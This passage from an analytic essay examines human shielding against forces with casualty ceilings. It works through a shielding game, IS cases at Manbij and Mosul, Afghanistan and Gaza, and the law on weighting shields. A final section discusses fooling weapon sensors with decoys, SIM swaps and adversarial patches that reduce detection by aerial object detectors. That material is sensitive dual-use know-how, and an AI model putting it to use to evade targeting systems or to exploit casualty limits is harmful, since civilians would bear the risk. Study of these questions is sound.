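The game assumes that each additional shield burdens the defender by the same amount. But using civilians as shields is a war crime, and many commanders would refuse to do it for any tank. Others might fear prosecution or the anger of their own supporters. If that fear adds a fixed burden F, however many shields are used, shielding under a known ceiling of four benefits the defender only if V exceeds 5k + F. Raising F reduces shielding without exposing any civilian to a higher ceiling. Krupiy (2021), in *Leaving the Dice for Play*, accepts that economic analysis captures self-interest as one motive in war, but criticizes applying it to humanitarian law.

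Other defenders may benefit when shields die. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, attributes Hamas's use of human shields both to Israel's wish to limit collateral damage and to Western sensitivity to civilian casualties. Suppose the outrage over each dead shield is worth 0.6k to the defender, and the tank is worth 8k. The defender still places five shields under a known ceiling of four and none under a known ceiling of eight, and nobody dies in either case. Under the secret ceiling, the defender now does best by placing four shields, for an expected gain of about 0.9k. The attacker kills them with probability 5/9, so an average of 2.2 shields die.

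In Humphreys's model, informed rebels deliberately draw fire only if they care more about their reputation than the state does and are already relatively popular. They also do so only if the public doesn't assume that one side must be inhumane if the other is humane.

Civilians may flee, refuse to serve as shields, or volunteer. Suppose the limit is four civilian deaths and a defender places five people as shields. If each has a 10% chance of leaving, there is a 41% chance that at least one does, and the attacker may then strike and kill the rest. The limit also allows a strike if a camera misses one of the five. A defender who expects such errors will place more than five people, so imperfect observation increases shielding as well as deaths.

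The game also lasts only one round. *A Chink in the Armor* (Artz 2012) applies research on learning to repeated encounters. People soon stop putting coins in a broken vending machine, but gamblers keep playing slot machines because they occasionally win. Artz argues that armies that hold fire only some of the time have turned shielding into a similar gamble. On this view, a random ceiling would be a mistake. A defender whose five shields worked five times out of nine might keep placing them for tanks worth 6k, although a defender in the game would place none.

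Artz concludes that armies should never let human shields stop them from attacking a military objective, and expects shielding to increase for a time before it ends. This policy would sacrifice people now used as shields on the prediction that the practice will end. The learning research concerns rewards to individuals, and Artz offers no measurements of how armed groups respond to a consistent policy. Artz's argument is still a reason to doubt that a defender would calculate odds as the game assumes.

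### How an opponent could infer the number

Keeping the ceiling secret helps only while the opponent cannot work it out. The Jerusalem Center, an Israeli policy institute, contends that a non-state force will use civilians as shields once it realizes its enemy is committed to protecting them. Such a force could also estimate the ceiling by watching which targets its enemy strikes.

If the ceiling is secret but constant, each encounter can help an opponent narrow down its value. An attacker who strikes a tank with four civilians beside it must have a ceiling of at least four. If the attacker then spares a tank with seven, the ceiling is below seven. If the attacker also spares a tank with five, the ceiling is four. Starting from nine possible values, well-chosen cases would identify the ceiling in at most four encounters. The opponent may not have to arrange any of them, since tanks often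 stop near houses in ordinary fighting. The opponent also doesn't need the exact number, because once six people have reliably protected a tank, it can use six every time.

Real observations are less clear. A tank with people beside it may survive only because the attacker had no drone overhead. Suppose the opponent thinks ceilings of four and eight are equally likely, and places five shields beside a tank. If the ceiling is eight, the attacker finds and strikes the tank on 60% of days. After one day without a strike, the probability that the ceiling is four rises to 71%, and after three such days it reaches 94%. A strike would suggest a ceiling of eight but would not prove it, because the attacker might have overlooked somebody or expected one of the five to survive.

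If the attacker draws a new ceiling for every target, an opponent can estimate the odds from past strikes but cannot predict the next draw. For example, an opponent that had watched strikes on 90 tanks with five shields each would, on average, have seen about 50 survive. Zając's tags, by contrast, would apply across a sector for several days, so an opponent could learn one on the first day and exploit it until the next revision.

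An opponent may find autonomous weapons easier to study than human commanders, because copies of the same software with the same settings should respond alike to the same scene. The opponent might also recover an intact weapon and read the price tag from its memory. The American and Israeli limits became public largely through leaks and interviews, so a force cannot assume that its own will stay secret.

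### Secrecy and randomness against accountability

Research on law enforcement gives some support to randomness. A Cato Institute research brief (2022) warns that regulated people adapt and find loopholes, and reports that random audits beat predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that intermittent police crackdowns can be part of the best strategy, and finds support in Belgian traffic data. The closest parallel to a random ceiling is in *Speed limits* (Jelnov and Klunover, 2021), which models a regulator who doesn't know how much each person gains from a harmful activity and fines people for exceeding a set level of it. Under a certain condition, punishing at random minimizes the harm.

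A speeding fine, however, falls on the driver. When a shielding gamble fails, the attacker kills the people the defender put at risk. A fine also encourages drivers to slow down, while a fixed limit encourages defenders to add more shields to avoid a strike.

The law also limits the range from which the ceiling can be drawn. If killing eight civilians to destroy a particular tank would be excessive, drawing a ceiling of eight cannot make it lawful. If the legal limit for that tank were four, the attacker could draw only from 0 to 4, which would deter no more shielding than a known ceiling of four. A random ceiling can deter more than a given fixed ceiling only where the law would also permit a higher fixed one.

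Random limits treat civilians in the same position unequally, whereas a fixed ceiling at least treats them alike. Suppose two families of five live beside identical tanks, and the software draws a limit of seven civilian deaths for one strike and three for the other. Only the first strike is allowed, and only that family dies. A commander could tell the survivors that both families faced the same risk, but could not point to any difference between the families or the tanks that explained the outcome.

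The attacker's own side can also game a draw. If a planner can draw again whenever a strike fails, ten draws give it a 69% chance of at least one eight. To prevent this, the software would have to make one draw per target and record it where the planner could not change it.

Keeping the ceilings secret makes outside checks harder. Civilians cannot tell how dangerous it is to stay near a tank, and courts and legislators cannot judge ceilings they have not seen. A force could reduce this problem by giving the ceilings to an independent inspector and publishing them after they expire, but if the ceilings changed little, the old values would help an opponent guess the new ones.

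A random limit can be announced ahead of time, as the crackdowns are in *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (2004), an earlier version of the policing study. An attacker could draw a ceiling from 0 to 8 each week and announce it. In the simple game no shields would die, because the defender would always know how many were enough to prevent a strike. Under a constant ceiling of four, the defender would place five people around a tank worth 6.5k every week. Under the announced random ceiling, the defender would shield that tank in six weeks out of nine on average, with a mean of 3.5 people in those weeks. But the defender would also shield a tank worth 3.5k whenever the ceiling was two or less, and would never shield it under the constant ceiling.

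Random audits vary who checks a case and when, without changing the rule. An attacker could similarly keep a fixed tag as the point at which the weapon must hold fire, but send an unpredictable share of the blocked targets to a human commander. The commander would weigh the actual advantage, so a tank blocking the main road could lose its protection while a parked one kept it. If commanders reviewed one blocked target in three and approved half of those strikes, five shields would protect a tank five times out of six, and shielding would be worthwhile above 6k instead of 5k. This would deter shielding only slightly, and five people would die in the sixth case, but only after an officer had decided that destroying that particular tank justified their deaths.

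## Human shields against forces with known casualty limits

In the shielding game, a defender who knows the casualty limit places just enough civilians around a target to exceed it. Fighters who exploited a real limit this way would put civilians where the attacker could see them, gather only slightly more than the limit allowed, and gather fewer after the limit fell and more after it rose. The war against Islamic State (IS), the armed group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, is a good place to look for this pattern because the American-led coalition used casualty cut-offs and the press had published some of them.

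### Deliberate shielding and fighting among civilians

The ban on human shields has no numerical threshold. Article 28 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids using the presence of protected people to make a place immune from military operations. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids the same use of civilians in general, including moving them to shield a target.

*A Changing Standard of Feasibility* (Flanagan, 2021), a legal study of the coalition's precautions in Mosul and Raqqa, describes two forms of human shielding. In active shielding, fighters force civilians to protect them or a military target. In passive shielding, fighters place themselves among civilians to deter an attack.

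Both forms of shielding involve a purpose, which an observer with a drone cannot see. Suppose a squad defending a bridge fires from an apartment block because it overlooks the bridge. If the squad would have chosen the same block had it been empty, the residents are in danger but the squad is not using them as shields. It is using them as shields if it chose the block because families live there, or if it locked them in. A force that fights among civilians without meaning to shield itself may still break the law, because the Protocol also requires defenders to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in densely populated areas.

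Stopping people from leaving is harder to classify. It keeps potential shields nearby, but a group that claims to govern a territory may also want to keep its population for other reasons.

### Manbij and the convoy that got away

In May 2016 the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a mainly Kurdish alliance backed by the United States, besieged the IS-held city of Manbij in northern Syria. About 70,000 civilians were caught in the area, according to The Intercept's *Civilian Death Toll From Coalition Airstrikes in Syria Could Be Single Largest* (2016), and IS had a headquarters in a hospital.

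The coalition's spokesman, Colonel Christopher Garver, said in July that IS was sending civilians towards the front line to draw fire. He thought it wanted to use their deaths as propaganda. But according to Stars and Stripes' *Coalition* (2016), he told reporters that human shields did not slow the air campaign any more than the coalition's existing precautions did.

Three encounters with IS convoys that summer show how those precautions worked. On 29 June, a large group of fighters fled the Iraqi city of Fallujah in vehicles that also carried civilians. Garver explained in the Washington Examiner's *U.S. says strike that may have killed more than 50 civilians* that the coalition attacked parts of the convoy only once everyone in them appeared to be armed. Stars and Stripes reports estimates of more than 100 vehicles destroyed and about 250 fighters killed.

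On 19 July, the coalition struck a convoy and nearby buildings in a village north of Manbij, where the SDF had seen fighters preparing to attack. One monitoring group estimated that at least 56 civilians died, and another put the number above 85. Garver said early reports suggested that civilians might have been mixed in with the fighters.

On 12 August, the last large group of fighters left Manbij with civilians in or on every vehicle. Colonel Garver said that the SDF commanders and the commander of the coalition's air forces had both decided not to fire (U.S. Department of Defense, *Department of Defense Press Briefing by Colonel Garver*, 2016). Some of the civilians were probably hostages and others probably came willingly, but the coalition could not tell them apart, so it treated them all as noncombatants. It tracked the vehicles north and found no opportunity to attack.

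A reporter asked whether IS had now found a way to get out of any city. Garver did not know why the fighters had acted as they did, but said "it looks like they certainly paid attention" to the disaster at Fallujah. The timing supports him, since IS put civilians in every vehicle six weeks after the coalition destroyed the vehicles that carried none.

The fighters could have known about the cut-off. Crawford (2016) discussed the term and its meaning in a January commentary for the radio station WBUR, and in April USA Today published the figure of up to ten civilians in some areas. But they did not need the number, because Garver said publicly on 22 July that the coalition would not shoot if it did not know what was in a vehicle. That statement alone would have given an IS commander good reason to put a civilian in every car.

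A limit of ten also does not explain the convoy well. A planner who wanted each strike to exceed that limit would need eleven civilians within range of it, and few cars can hold that many as well as a fighter. If each vehicle had carried two or three civilians, the coalition could have attacked the vehicles one at a time without exceeding the limit in any strike. One civilian per vehicle would be enough to exceed a limit of zero, and the limit did vary by target. One could also be enough to deter a strike if the commanders had no limit in mind and judged the harm excessive.

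Garver estimated that there were between one hundred and a couple of hundred fighters, and an unnamed official quoted in PBS's *Hundreds of ISIS vehicles were allowed to leave Syrian city* (2016) estimated that there were a couple of hundred vehicles. If both estimates are roughly right, each vehicle held about one fighter on average, so the military advantage of destroying a vehicle would have been small compared with the harm to the civilians inside.

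### Mosul

Iraqi forces, with coalition air support, began their offensive to retake Mosul, the largest city IS held, on 16 October 2016, according to CIVIC and InterAction's *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017). There is strong evidence that IS deliberately used civilians as shields in the battle that followed. The UN human rights office said IS was forcing civilians to move to sites where its fighters were based and preventing others from leaving, according to UN News Centre's *UN receives reports of executions and use of human shields by ISIL*. Amnesty International, which also accused the coalition and Iraqi forces of unlawful attacks, found that IS had systematically moved people into combat zones. Fighters shot at residents who tried to escape and mined the exit routes.

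Much of this shielding differed from the game because many of the civilians in Mosul were out of sight, and a shield deters an attacker only if the attacker knows it is there. A commander who wanted to use a coalition limit would have done better to keep civilians where the coalition could see them. Flanagan quotes a study in which Iraqi forces describe several families crammed into one house or locked in a basement. Fighters also knocked holes between buildings so that they could move without drones seeing them.

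Hiding civilians makes more sense as a way to worsen the consequences of attacks than as a way to prevent them. International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, attributes both aims to IS. But families also hid in basements to survive the bombing.

The coalition did not always hold its fire in Mosul. In the al-Thawra neighbourhood, one fighter entered a house that held about 104 civilians. He left by the main gate, and the coalition bombed the house an hour later. Flanagan argues that the coalition should have cancelled the strike when he left. She adds that even if surveillance had missed his exit, planners who knew how IS packed people into houses could have expected an attack on one man to cause excessive harm.

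In December 2016, three months before the worst of these strikes, the coalition removed a layer of review in Baghdad and let commanders nearer the front call in air strikes. Human rights groups linked this change to the rising death toll. The Washington Times (2017) reported that General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition, denied that the new rules were the cause.

The change is a poor test of the game because it altered who approved a strike, and there is no public evidence that it raised the number of civilians a strike could endanger. In February, the fighting also moved to the older, more crowded western half of the city, where IS had less ground left and more people in it. Even if the fighters had known about the new rules and wanted to use fewer shields, they would have had few places free of civilians to go.

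Estimates of the death toll in Mosul differ too much to show how much human shields protected anyone. UNHCR's *UN report concludes ISIL committed 'international crimes' during Mosul battle* says at least 2,521 civilians were killed in nine months, mostly by ISIL. Flanagan cites an estimate that coalition-led attacks killed 5,805 in west Mosul between February and June 2017 alone.

### The al-Jadida strike

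The deadliest confirmed coalition strike of the war hit the al-Jadida district of west Mosul on the morning of 17 March 2017. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) gives the American account, written by the air force general who led the investigation.

Iraqi counter-terrorism soldiers were advancing into an area that 35 to 40 IS fighters controlled. Two snipers on the second floor of a house were firing on them effectively, so the Iraqi commanders asked for an air strike. The coalition's strike cell in Erbil chose a GBU-38, a 500-pound-class guided bomb with 192 pounds of explosive. Its steel case could break through the roof, and a delayed fuse would keep most of the effects inside. The officer who approved the strike expected damage only on the second floor. Engineers later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more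 than 16% to 20% of the building.

Instead the house collapsed. The strike killed 101 civilians sheltering inside, four more next door and, by Isler's account, the two snipers. Another 36 people who may have been in the house remained unaccounted for. The strike was the sixth of 81 coalition attacks that day in support of the Iraqi advance.

Isler gives no numerical casualty estimate, but the approving officer did not know that anyone except the snipers was in the house, so the expected toll there was presumably zero and any harm ceiling would have allowed the strike. The choice of munition depended on the same mistake. A delayed fuse moves the explosion indoors to protect people in the street and in neighbouring houses. This is a real precaution if the building is otherwise empty, but here it moved the explosion towards more than a hundred people on the floors below.

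#### The finding about explosives

Isler concludes that the bomb set off explosives that IS had stored on the second storey. Investigators found traces of PETN and nitroglycerin, which the bomb did not contain. They also found a crater and the worst structural damage at the rear of the building, although the bomb had hit the front. They estimated that the stored explosives amounted to more than four times the bomb's charge, which would put them at 350 kilograms or more.

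Residents give a different account. Before the investigation was published, reporters interviewed seven people who had lived nearby or sheltered in the house (Associated Press, *Witnesses*, 2017).

| Question | American investigation | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Why were people there? | A well-known neighbour invited displaced families to shelter with him | The same; nobody forced them in |
| Were fighters in the house? | Two snipers on the second storey | No; one man had heard that a single fighter fired from the roof and ran |
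| Were there explosives? | Yes, a large amount at the rear of the second storey | No |

American officials first suggested that IS might have crammed people into the house. The investigation dropped that claim, so the residents were right about that. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that when the Pentagon published its findings, people in the district again rejected its account of the snipers and the secondary explosion. Rudaw also reported that the Iraqi military had at first denied that an air strike caused the deaths. The military put the toll at 61, while civil defence workers counted at least 137 bodies. Airwars suggests that claims of 500 or more deaths may combine several days of attacks in the neighbourhood.

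Both accounts of the explosives have problems. The residents cannot easily explain why the crater was at the opposite end of the house from the bomb. But Ali Zanoun, who survived under the rubble for five days, told the Associated Press that armed men had never been in the house, and that the women stayed in the basement and the men on the two floors above. If men were living on the upper floor, somebody should have noticed hundreds of kilograms of explosives there. Isler, however, places the civilians only on the lower two floors. The military has not released the samples for independent tests, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

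If Isler is right, the planners predicted the bomb's effects correctly but did not know what was in the building, and the American estimation method leaves out secondary explosions anyway. If the residents are right, a bomb that should have damaged a fifth of the house destroyed all of it, so the model was badly wrong about the bomb or the building. In that case, a smaller weapon might have saved most of the people inside. Flanagan lists several that the coalition had in west Mosul but used inconsistently, including small laser-guided rockets and low-yield munitions. Any of them might still have destroyed the building if it was full of explosives.

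#### What the fighters may have intended

According to Pulse Nigeria's *US probe finds more than 100 civilians killed in Mosul air strike*, American officials said IS might have rigged the building and used the snipers to provoke an attack. Isler's witnesses, if reliable, show that the fighters knew about the civilians. The fighters had told the next-door neighbour to take his family away by the morning of 17 March and said they would not be to blame for what happened if he stayed.

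That warning could fit a plan to provoke a strike or to blow up the house when Iraqi troops reached it, or it could simply have meant that a battle was coming. It does not suggest shielding in the usual sense, since people who want shields do not tell them to leave. A casualty limit would not have protected the snipers in any of these cases, because nobody in the strike cell knew civilians were there.

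#### Whether planners could have known

Isler concludes that the approving officer could not have predicted the civilians' presence. Iraqi soldiers had watched the sector for three days and had seen no civilians enter or use the house.

However, the coalition had also watched IS drive families out of their homes in the district, and those families needed somewhere else to shelter. Another neighbour told the Associated Press that he too had more than 100 people in his house. A few days earlier, a missile had hit a car bomb several blocks away and killed 27 people sheltering nearby. Flanagan holds that the duty to take feasible precautions includes learning from such experience. She cites a study in which Iraqi forces acknowledged that watching the outside of a building for hours cannot show that it is empty. Surveillance aircraft were mostly used to confirm where friendly troops were.

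When a drone misses most hidden civilians, seeing nobody at a house is weak evidence that the house is empty. Suppose half the houses in a district hide families, and the drone spots a hidden family only one time in five. If it sees nobody at a house, the chance that a family is inside falls only from 50% to about 44%. If hidden groups average 20 people, the expected number inside is still about nine, so a planner who enters zero is undercounting.

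Precautions have to be feasible, and commanders with troops under fire cannot always wait for better information. But when the enemy is known to hide civilians, commanders can at least stop assuming that none are present because none are visible.

### Taliban responses in Afghanistan

The American limit changed much more sharply in Afghanistan. In 2008, strikes reportedly needed approval from senior officials if they were expected to cause more than 35 civilian casualties. By about 2010, pre-planned strikes needed that approval if even one civilian casualty was expected. If those officials always refused, a defender in the shielding game would have needed 36 civilians to protect a target before the change and only one after it. The Taliban should then have used fewer shields at each site but shielded many more sites.

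A directive that NATO's command in Afghanistan issued in August 2010 went further. According to Gillard, commanders had to determine that no civilians were present before they approved a strike, and could not attack if it was impossible to assess the risk. Under that rule, a fighter might not need a human shield, because a walled compound that no camera could see into would protect him just as well. NATO announced the directive publicly, so Taliban commanders did not have to infer it from experience.

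Flanagan includes the Taliban among groups that have used human shields, but that does not show that the Taliban changed their behavior in response to the new rules. To test for that, researchers would need records of how often fighters operated from occupied compounds before and after each change, and there appears to be no such published series. They would also need to account for the many additional troops the United States sent to Afghanistan in the same period, because more patrols near villages would produce more fighting among civilians even if the Taliban ignored the directive.

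Even if the Taliban did respond to the restrictions, that would not prove that the restrictions harmed civilians. McNeal reports that casualty incidents fell dramatically after one command restricted strikes on compounds, which suggests that the Taliban did not cancel out the benefit there.

### The dispute over Hamas

Israel says that Hamas uses civilians as human shields. The best evidence for this would concern the places Hamas chose to build or use. A tunnel under an apartment block stays there for years, and whoever digs it knows who lives above it. If Hamas chose the route because the residents would discourage an attack, this is passive shielding, even if its fighters never gave the residents an order.

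Critics reply that Gaza is so small and crowded that an armed group there will be near civilians almost wherever it goes. This argument is strongest for fighters at home, because a man who sleeps in his family's house is not necessarily using his family as shields. It is weaker for a weapons store if Hamas could have put it in an orchard.

Both sides may therefore be right about different sites, and a general claim about whether Hamas uses human shields cannot settle whether a particular family was a shield. Either way, the family's presence still counts when Israel decides whether to attack.

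There is little evidence that Hamas exploited a specific Israeli casualty limit. The order of 7 October 2023 that allowed a strike to endanger up to 20 civilians was internal, and The New York Times did not reveal it until December 2024. Hamas could have inferred a change from the strikes. But a limit of 20 would have protected a fighter only if at least 21 civilians were in the house with him, so staying home with a family of eight would not have been enough.

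### What caused the shielding

Human shields are used even against forces that have no numerical casualty limit. *A Chink in the Armor* gives several examples. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took 370 UN peacekeepers hostage and tied them to bridge supports and other sites to prevent NATO air strikes. In Syria, government soldiers travelling to raid a village made children stand at the windows of their bus so that the children's relatives would not shoot. The Israeli army demoted soldiers for using a Palestinian boy as a shield in Gaza. These shield users relied on, or at least hoped for, their opponents' reluctance to kill particular people, and none of them was trying to push expected casualties past a cut-off.

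To show that a casualty limit led fighters to use human shields, one would need evidence that they knew the limit and acted differently because of it. The Manbij convoy comes closest. The fighters had a recent lesson and a published policy to draw on, they clearly changed their behavior, and the coalition held its fire. This is good evidence that IS exploited the coalition's restraint, but there is no sign that fighters chose the number of civilians in the vehicles to exceed a limit of ten. In Mosul, the civilians were concealed, so they could not have deterred an attack under any limit.

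Better evidence might include a captured order that told fighters how many civilians to keep at each site. Researchers could also count the civilians at many targets and look for a cluster just above the limit. If the limit dropped from ten to five and the cluster moved from eleven to six, chance or the size of local families would be unlikely to explain the shift.

The coalition has disputed that its limits set a value on targets. In October 2017, Isler said American commanders do not "put a human value on a military target", whether five civilians or ten, according to The Washington Times (2017). His statement can be consistent with a cut-off that only decides who approves a strike. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. Comparing opponents' behavior before and after the removal would be a weak test of the values' effect, because the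 change attracted little attention and fighters who never heard of it would have had no reason to act differently.

The rising death toll in 2017 also does not show how much shielding there was. Defense One (2017) found no consensus on why civilian deaths had increased, and listed human shields among the possible causes, along with the move into cities, faulty intelligence, delegated approvals and more aggressive tactics. Any of the other four could have raised the toll without a change in how IS treated civilians.

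### How human shields should count

An attacker's legal duties still apply when the enemy uses human shields. Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I states this expressly, and in Kupreškić (2000) the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected the idea that one side's violations excuse the other's. Britain has reserved a right to take some otherwise prohibited measures to make an enemy stop its violations, but only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Lawyers still disagree about how much weight to give human shields when assessing proportionality.

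#### Full weight

One argument for counting every human shield in full is that the victims have done nothing to lose their protection. If gunmen lock a family in a basement and an attacking force counts each member as half a civilian, a strike can become acceptable because someone else has already committed a crime against the family. People with little choice about where they are would then have less protection than other civilians.

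Software that discounts shields would also have to tell hostages from willing companions, which the coalition could not do at Manbij even though it watched the convoy closely. Mistakes would harm people who merely lived near the target.

#### A discount for involuntary shields

Supporters of a discount think giving shields full weight rewards the side that breaks the law. In their view, the defender created the danger, so it should bear most of the responsibility, as a robber normally does when police accidentally shoot his hostage. They add that an army also has a duty to its own soldiers, so if shields protect a machine gun, a decision to hold fire should take into account the soldiers the gun would kill.

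The lawyer Yoram Dinstein, whom Artz cites for this view, accepts that shielding will cause more civilian casualties but argues that these casualties are not necessarily excessive. Others would allow more harm only when an enemy uses shields systematically, because stopping the practice would then be a larger military gain.

The hostage comparison supports blaming the robber for a hostage's death more clearly than it supports shooting. Even if police hold the robber responsible, they must still give the hostage's life full weight when deciding whether to fire. Likewise, the soldiers' safety can count as part of the military advantage without reducing the weight given to civilians' lives.

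#### Voluntary shields

Some lawyers would give no weight to civilians who choose to act as shields. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and a person who deliberately protects a weapon is helping one side to fight. But someone who stands on a roof impedes an attack only because the law protects her, and it would be odd if relying on that protection were enough to remove it. A crowd that physically blocks soldiers from crossing a bridge is a stronger case of direct participation.

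Choice can also be hard to establish. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi government offered food to civilians who gathered at Baghdad's palaces. A hungry person who accepted might formally count as a volunteer. The people in the al-Jadida house had gone there voluntarily, but to find shelter, not to protect snipers.

#### A uniform rule

Artz's rule that shields should never stop an attack would end these distinctions. Under any compromise, such as discounting harm to shields or making an exception for volunteers, shielding would still sometimes work. The events of summer 2016 fit that worry. IS lost one convoy after the coalition separated out its civilians, lost fighters in a strike that may also have killed dozens of civilians, and then escaped from Manbij untouched.

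Artz predicts that shielding would end only after a temporary rise, during which fighters might choose children as shields. The legal argument for accepting this is that the future safety of all civilians is a military advantage large enough to outweigh the harm from any one strike.

That claim stretches the law far, because the end of shielding everywhere is hardly a "concrete and direct" gain from destroying one machine gun. If a planner did count it, they would also have to count everyone who dies while fighters learn the lesson, since Gillard's condition requires advantage and harm to cover the same set of strikes. And if the advantage always outweighed the harm, the proportionality rule would never prohibit a strike.

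The IS cases show a further weakness in the prediction. A uniform rule removes the reward for deterring an attack, but Garver described fighters who sent civilians forward because they wanted the civilians shot. If the attacker never holds fire, an opponent who gains from the propaganda is rewarded every time.

Artz offers a less violent reading of the rule, in which the attacker always achieves the military objective but does not necessarily shoot the shields. The coalition did this at Fallujah. It followed the convoy until the civilians and fighters had separated, then destroyed the fighters' vehicles, so the shields only delayed the attack. This will not always work, since a tank can keep firing while the attacker waits and a convoy can reach a town. Where waiting is feasible, the duty of precaution already supports it, and waiting makes shielding less useful without giving anyone's life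 less weight.

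## Manipulated signatures in phones, decoys and images

Instead of endangering civilians by placing them beside a tank, an opponent can sometimes protect it, or draw fire onto the wrong place, by changing only what the attacker's sensors detect. A signature is the observable pattern, such as an image, a phone record or a movement, by which a system classifies a person or object. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons strike when sensor data match a generalized target profile, such as a vehicle's shape, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction. Anything that fits the profile, including a good imitation, can trigger a strike.

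This is an adversarial Goodhart effect on the system's inputs. Some of these deceptions, such as hiding a launcher, work without any knowledge of the harm ceiling. But an opponent needs at least a rough idea of the ceiling to inflate the civilian count effectively.

### How a false signature changes the decision

Suppose a weapon has a limit of five expected civilian deaths per attack. If a rocket launcher looks like a civilian lorry, the software finds no target and never checks the limit. If six fighters standing beside a tank look like civilians, the software estimates that attacking the tank would kill six civilians, and the weapon does not fire.

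A dummy launcher has the opposite effect. The software assigns it the value of a real one, so an attack estimated to kill four people living next door passes the limit. Under a ratio limit of 0.5 deaths per point of advantage, scoring the dummy at 20 points could allow an attack that kills ten people for no military gain.

The worst error is mistaking civilians for a military target. If the software classifies a minibus carrying seven farm workers as a troop carrier, it counts destroying the minibus as a military advantage and leaves the seven workers out of the civilian count.

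| False appearance | Error in the test | Decision moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher looks like a civilian lorry | No target found | Holding fire |
| Fighters beside a target look like civilians | Harm too high | Holding fire |
| Dummy looks like a launcher | Advantage too high | Attack |
| Civilian minibus looks like a troop carrier | Advantage too high, harm too low | Attack |
| Empty house looks full | Harm too high | Holding fire |
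| Full house looks empty | Harm too low | Attack |

Opponents usually want the attacker to hold fire. But they may gain from an attack if it wastes an expensive missile, or if they can use the civilian deaths as propaganda.

An opponent could add active phones or silence existing ones to cause either of the last two errors in a phone-based estimate like the one Israeli officers used in Gaza. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has done this deliberately.

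### Decoys in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days in 1999, and its pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences. That September, NATO announced it had confirmed hits on 93 tanks in Kosovo. *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Barry and Thomas, 2000), a Newsweek article, reported that an unpublished US Air Force study had found only 14 destroyed tanks. The article also described fake artillery made from logs and old truck wheels, and a fake bridge of plastic sheeting that NATO aircraft hit repeatedly while the real one stood a few hundred yards away.

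The use of decoys is well documented, but it is unclear how much of the gap between 93 and 14 they explain. Some of the gap could also come from damaged tanks that Yugoslav forces towed away, or from hits that did not destroy a tank. The Pentagon disputed Newsweek's account and defended the higher figure.

A harm ceiling would not have helped expose the decoys. A fake bridge on an empty stretch of river endangers no civilians, so an attack on it passes any ceiling. A planner who prefers low estimates might choose it over a real bridge with traffic on it.

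### Dummy launchers and tyres in the war in Ukraine

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. Hudson (2022) reported in The Washington Post's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* that Russian drones spotted the copies and passed their locations to ships in the Black Sea. Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that the decoys drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. The Post reviewed photographs of the decoys, but the missile count comes from officials who had an interest in presenting the deception as a success.

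Satellite images from 2023 showed that Russia had covered the wings of real bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres. A NATO official told CNN at the time that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In 2024, according to The War Zone, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognize a plane.

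The tyres are documented, but their purpose is inferred, and no one has published data on how often they caused a weapon to miss. Videos of Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 show strikes on bombers with tyres on their wings. Human pilots reportedly guided those drones, so the videos are weak evidence about whether tyres fool image-recognition software.

### SIM cards that change hands

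A phone's location shows where a device is, and an attacker has to infer who is carrying it. For *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program*, an article in The Intercept, Scahill and Greenwald (2014) interviewed a former drone operator who had worked with American special operations forces. He said some Taliban leaders, knowing how the Americans tracked them, distributed SIM cards at random among their fighters. At some meetings, he said, everyone put their cards in a bag and left with a different one. Others who did not know about the tracking lent their phones to friends or relatives.

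This account comes mainly from one anonymous source, and the public cannot tell how many strikes the swapping misdirected. A White House spokeswoman told The Intercept that American assessments did not rely on a single piece of information.

The ceiling test can go wrong in two ways when a phone has changed hands. Suppose planners have tracked a commander's phone to a house and expect a strike to kill him and three civilians. If a junior fighter has the phone, the harm estimate is still correct but the military advantage is much smaller. If the commander's civilian brother has it, the strike would kill four civilians and gain no military advantage. Both strikes would pass a ceiling of five civilian deaths.

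Phones can also mislead an attacker when nobody intends to deceive. An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, because they lost them or gave them to a friend or wife. A military cannot easily tell an evasive swap from an ordinary one, because both produce the same record.

### Tests of patterns that mislead aerial detectors

Researchers have tested printed patterns that make image-recognition software less likely to detect an object. The most useful outdoor test of cars seen from above is still *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used three cars and a detector called YOLOv3. The researchers designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detector. They first added the patterns to existing images, then placed printed versions on or around the real cars. They filmed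 at two sites, one from the height of a ten-storey building and the other from a drone at about 60 metres.

| Site and placement | Fall in detector's confidence, digital test | Fall outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, around the car | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 25% to 79% |

On the side street, the placement that worked best in the digital test worked worst outdoors. Roof patterns lost little of their effect on the side street, but results in the car park varied greatly from car to car. The digital and outdoor figures are only roughly comparable, because the outdoor test compared separate footage of each car with and without the pattern.

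A fall in a detector's confidence also does not always hide the car. Suppose the detector reports a vehicle when its confidence is at least 0.5, and would normally give this car 0.9. A 25% fall leaves about 0.68, so the detector still reports the car, while an 80% fall leaves 0.18, so it no longer does.

The outdoor test had no random pattern for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from simply covering part of the car. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) provides digital evidence that covering matters. Without any pattern, the detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was 56%. It fell to between 6% and 11% with patterns designed against the detector, and to between 20% and 40% with random ones. On the roof, a random pattern caused nearly three-quarters of the drop that a designed one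 did. Simulated bad weather alone reduced average precision from 56% to 34%.

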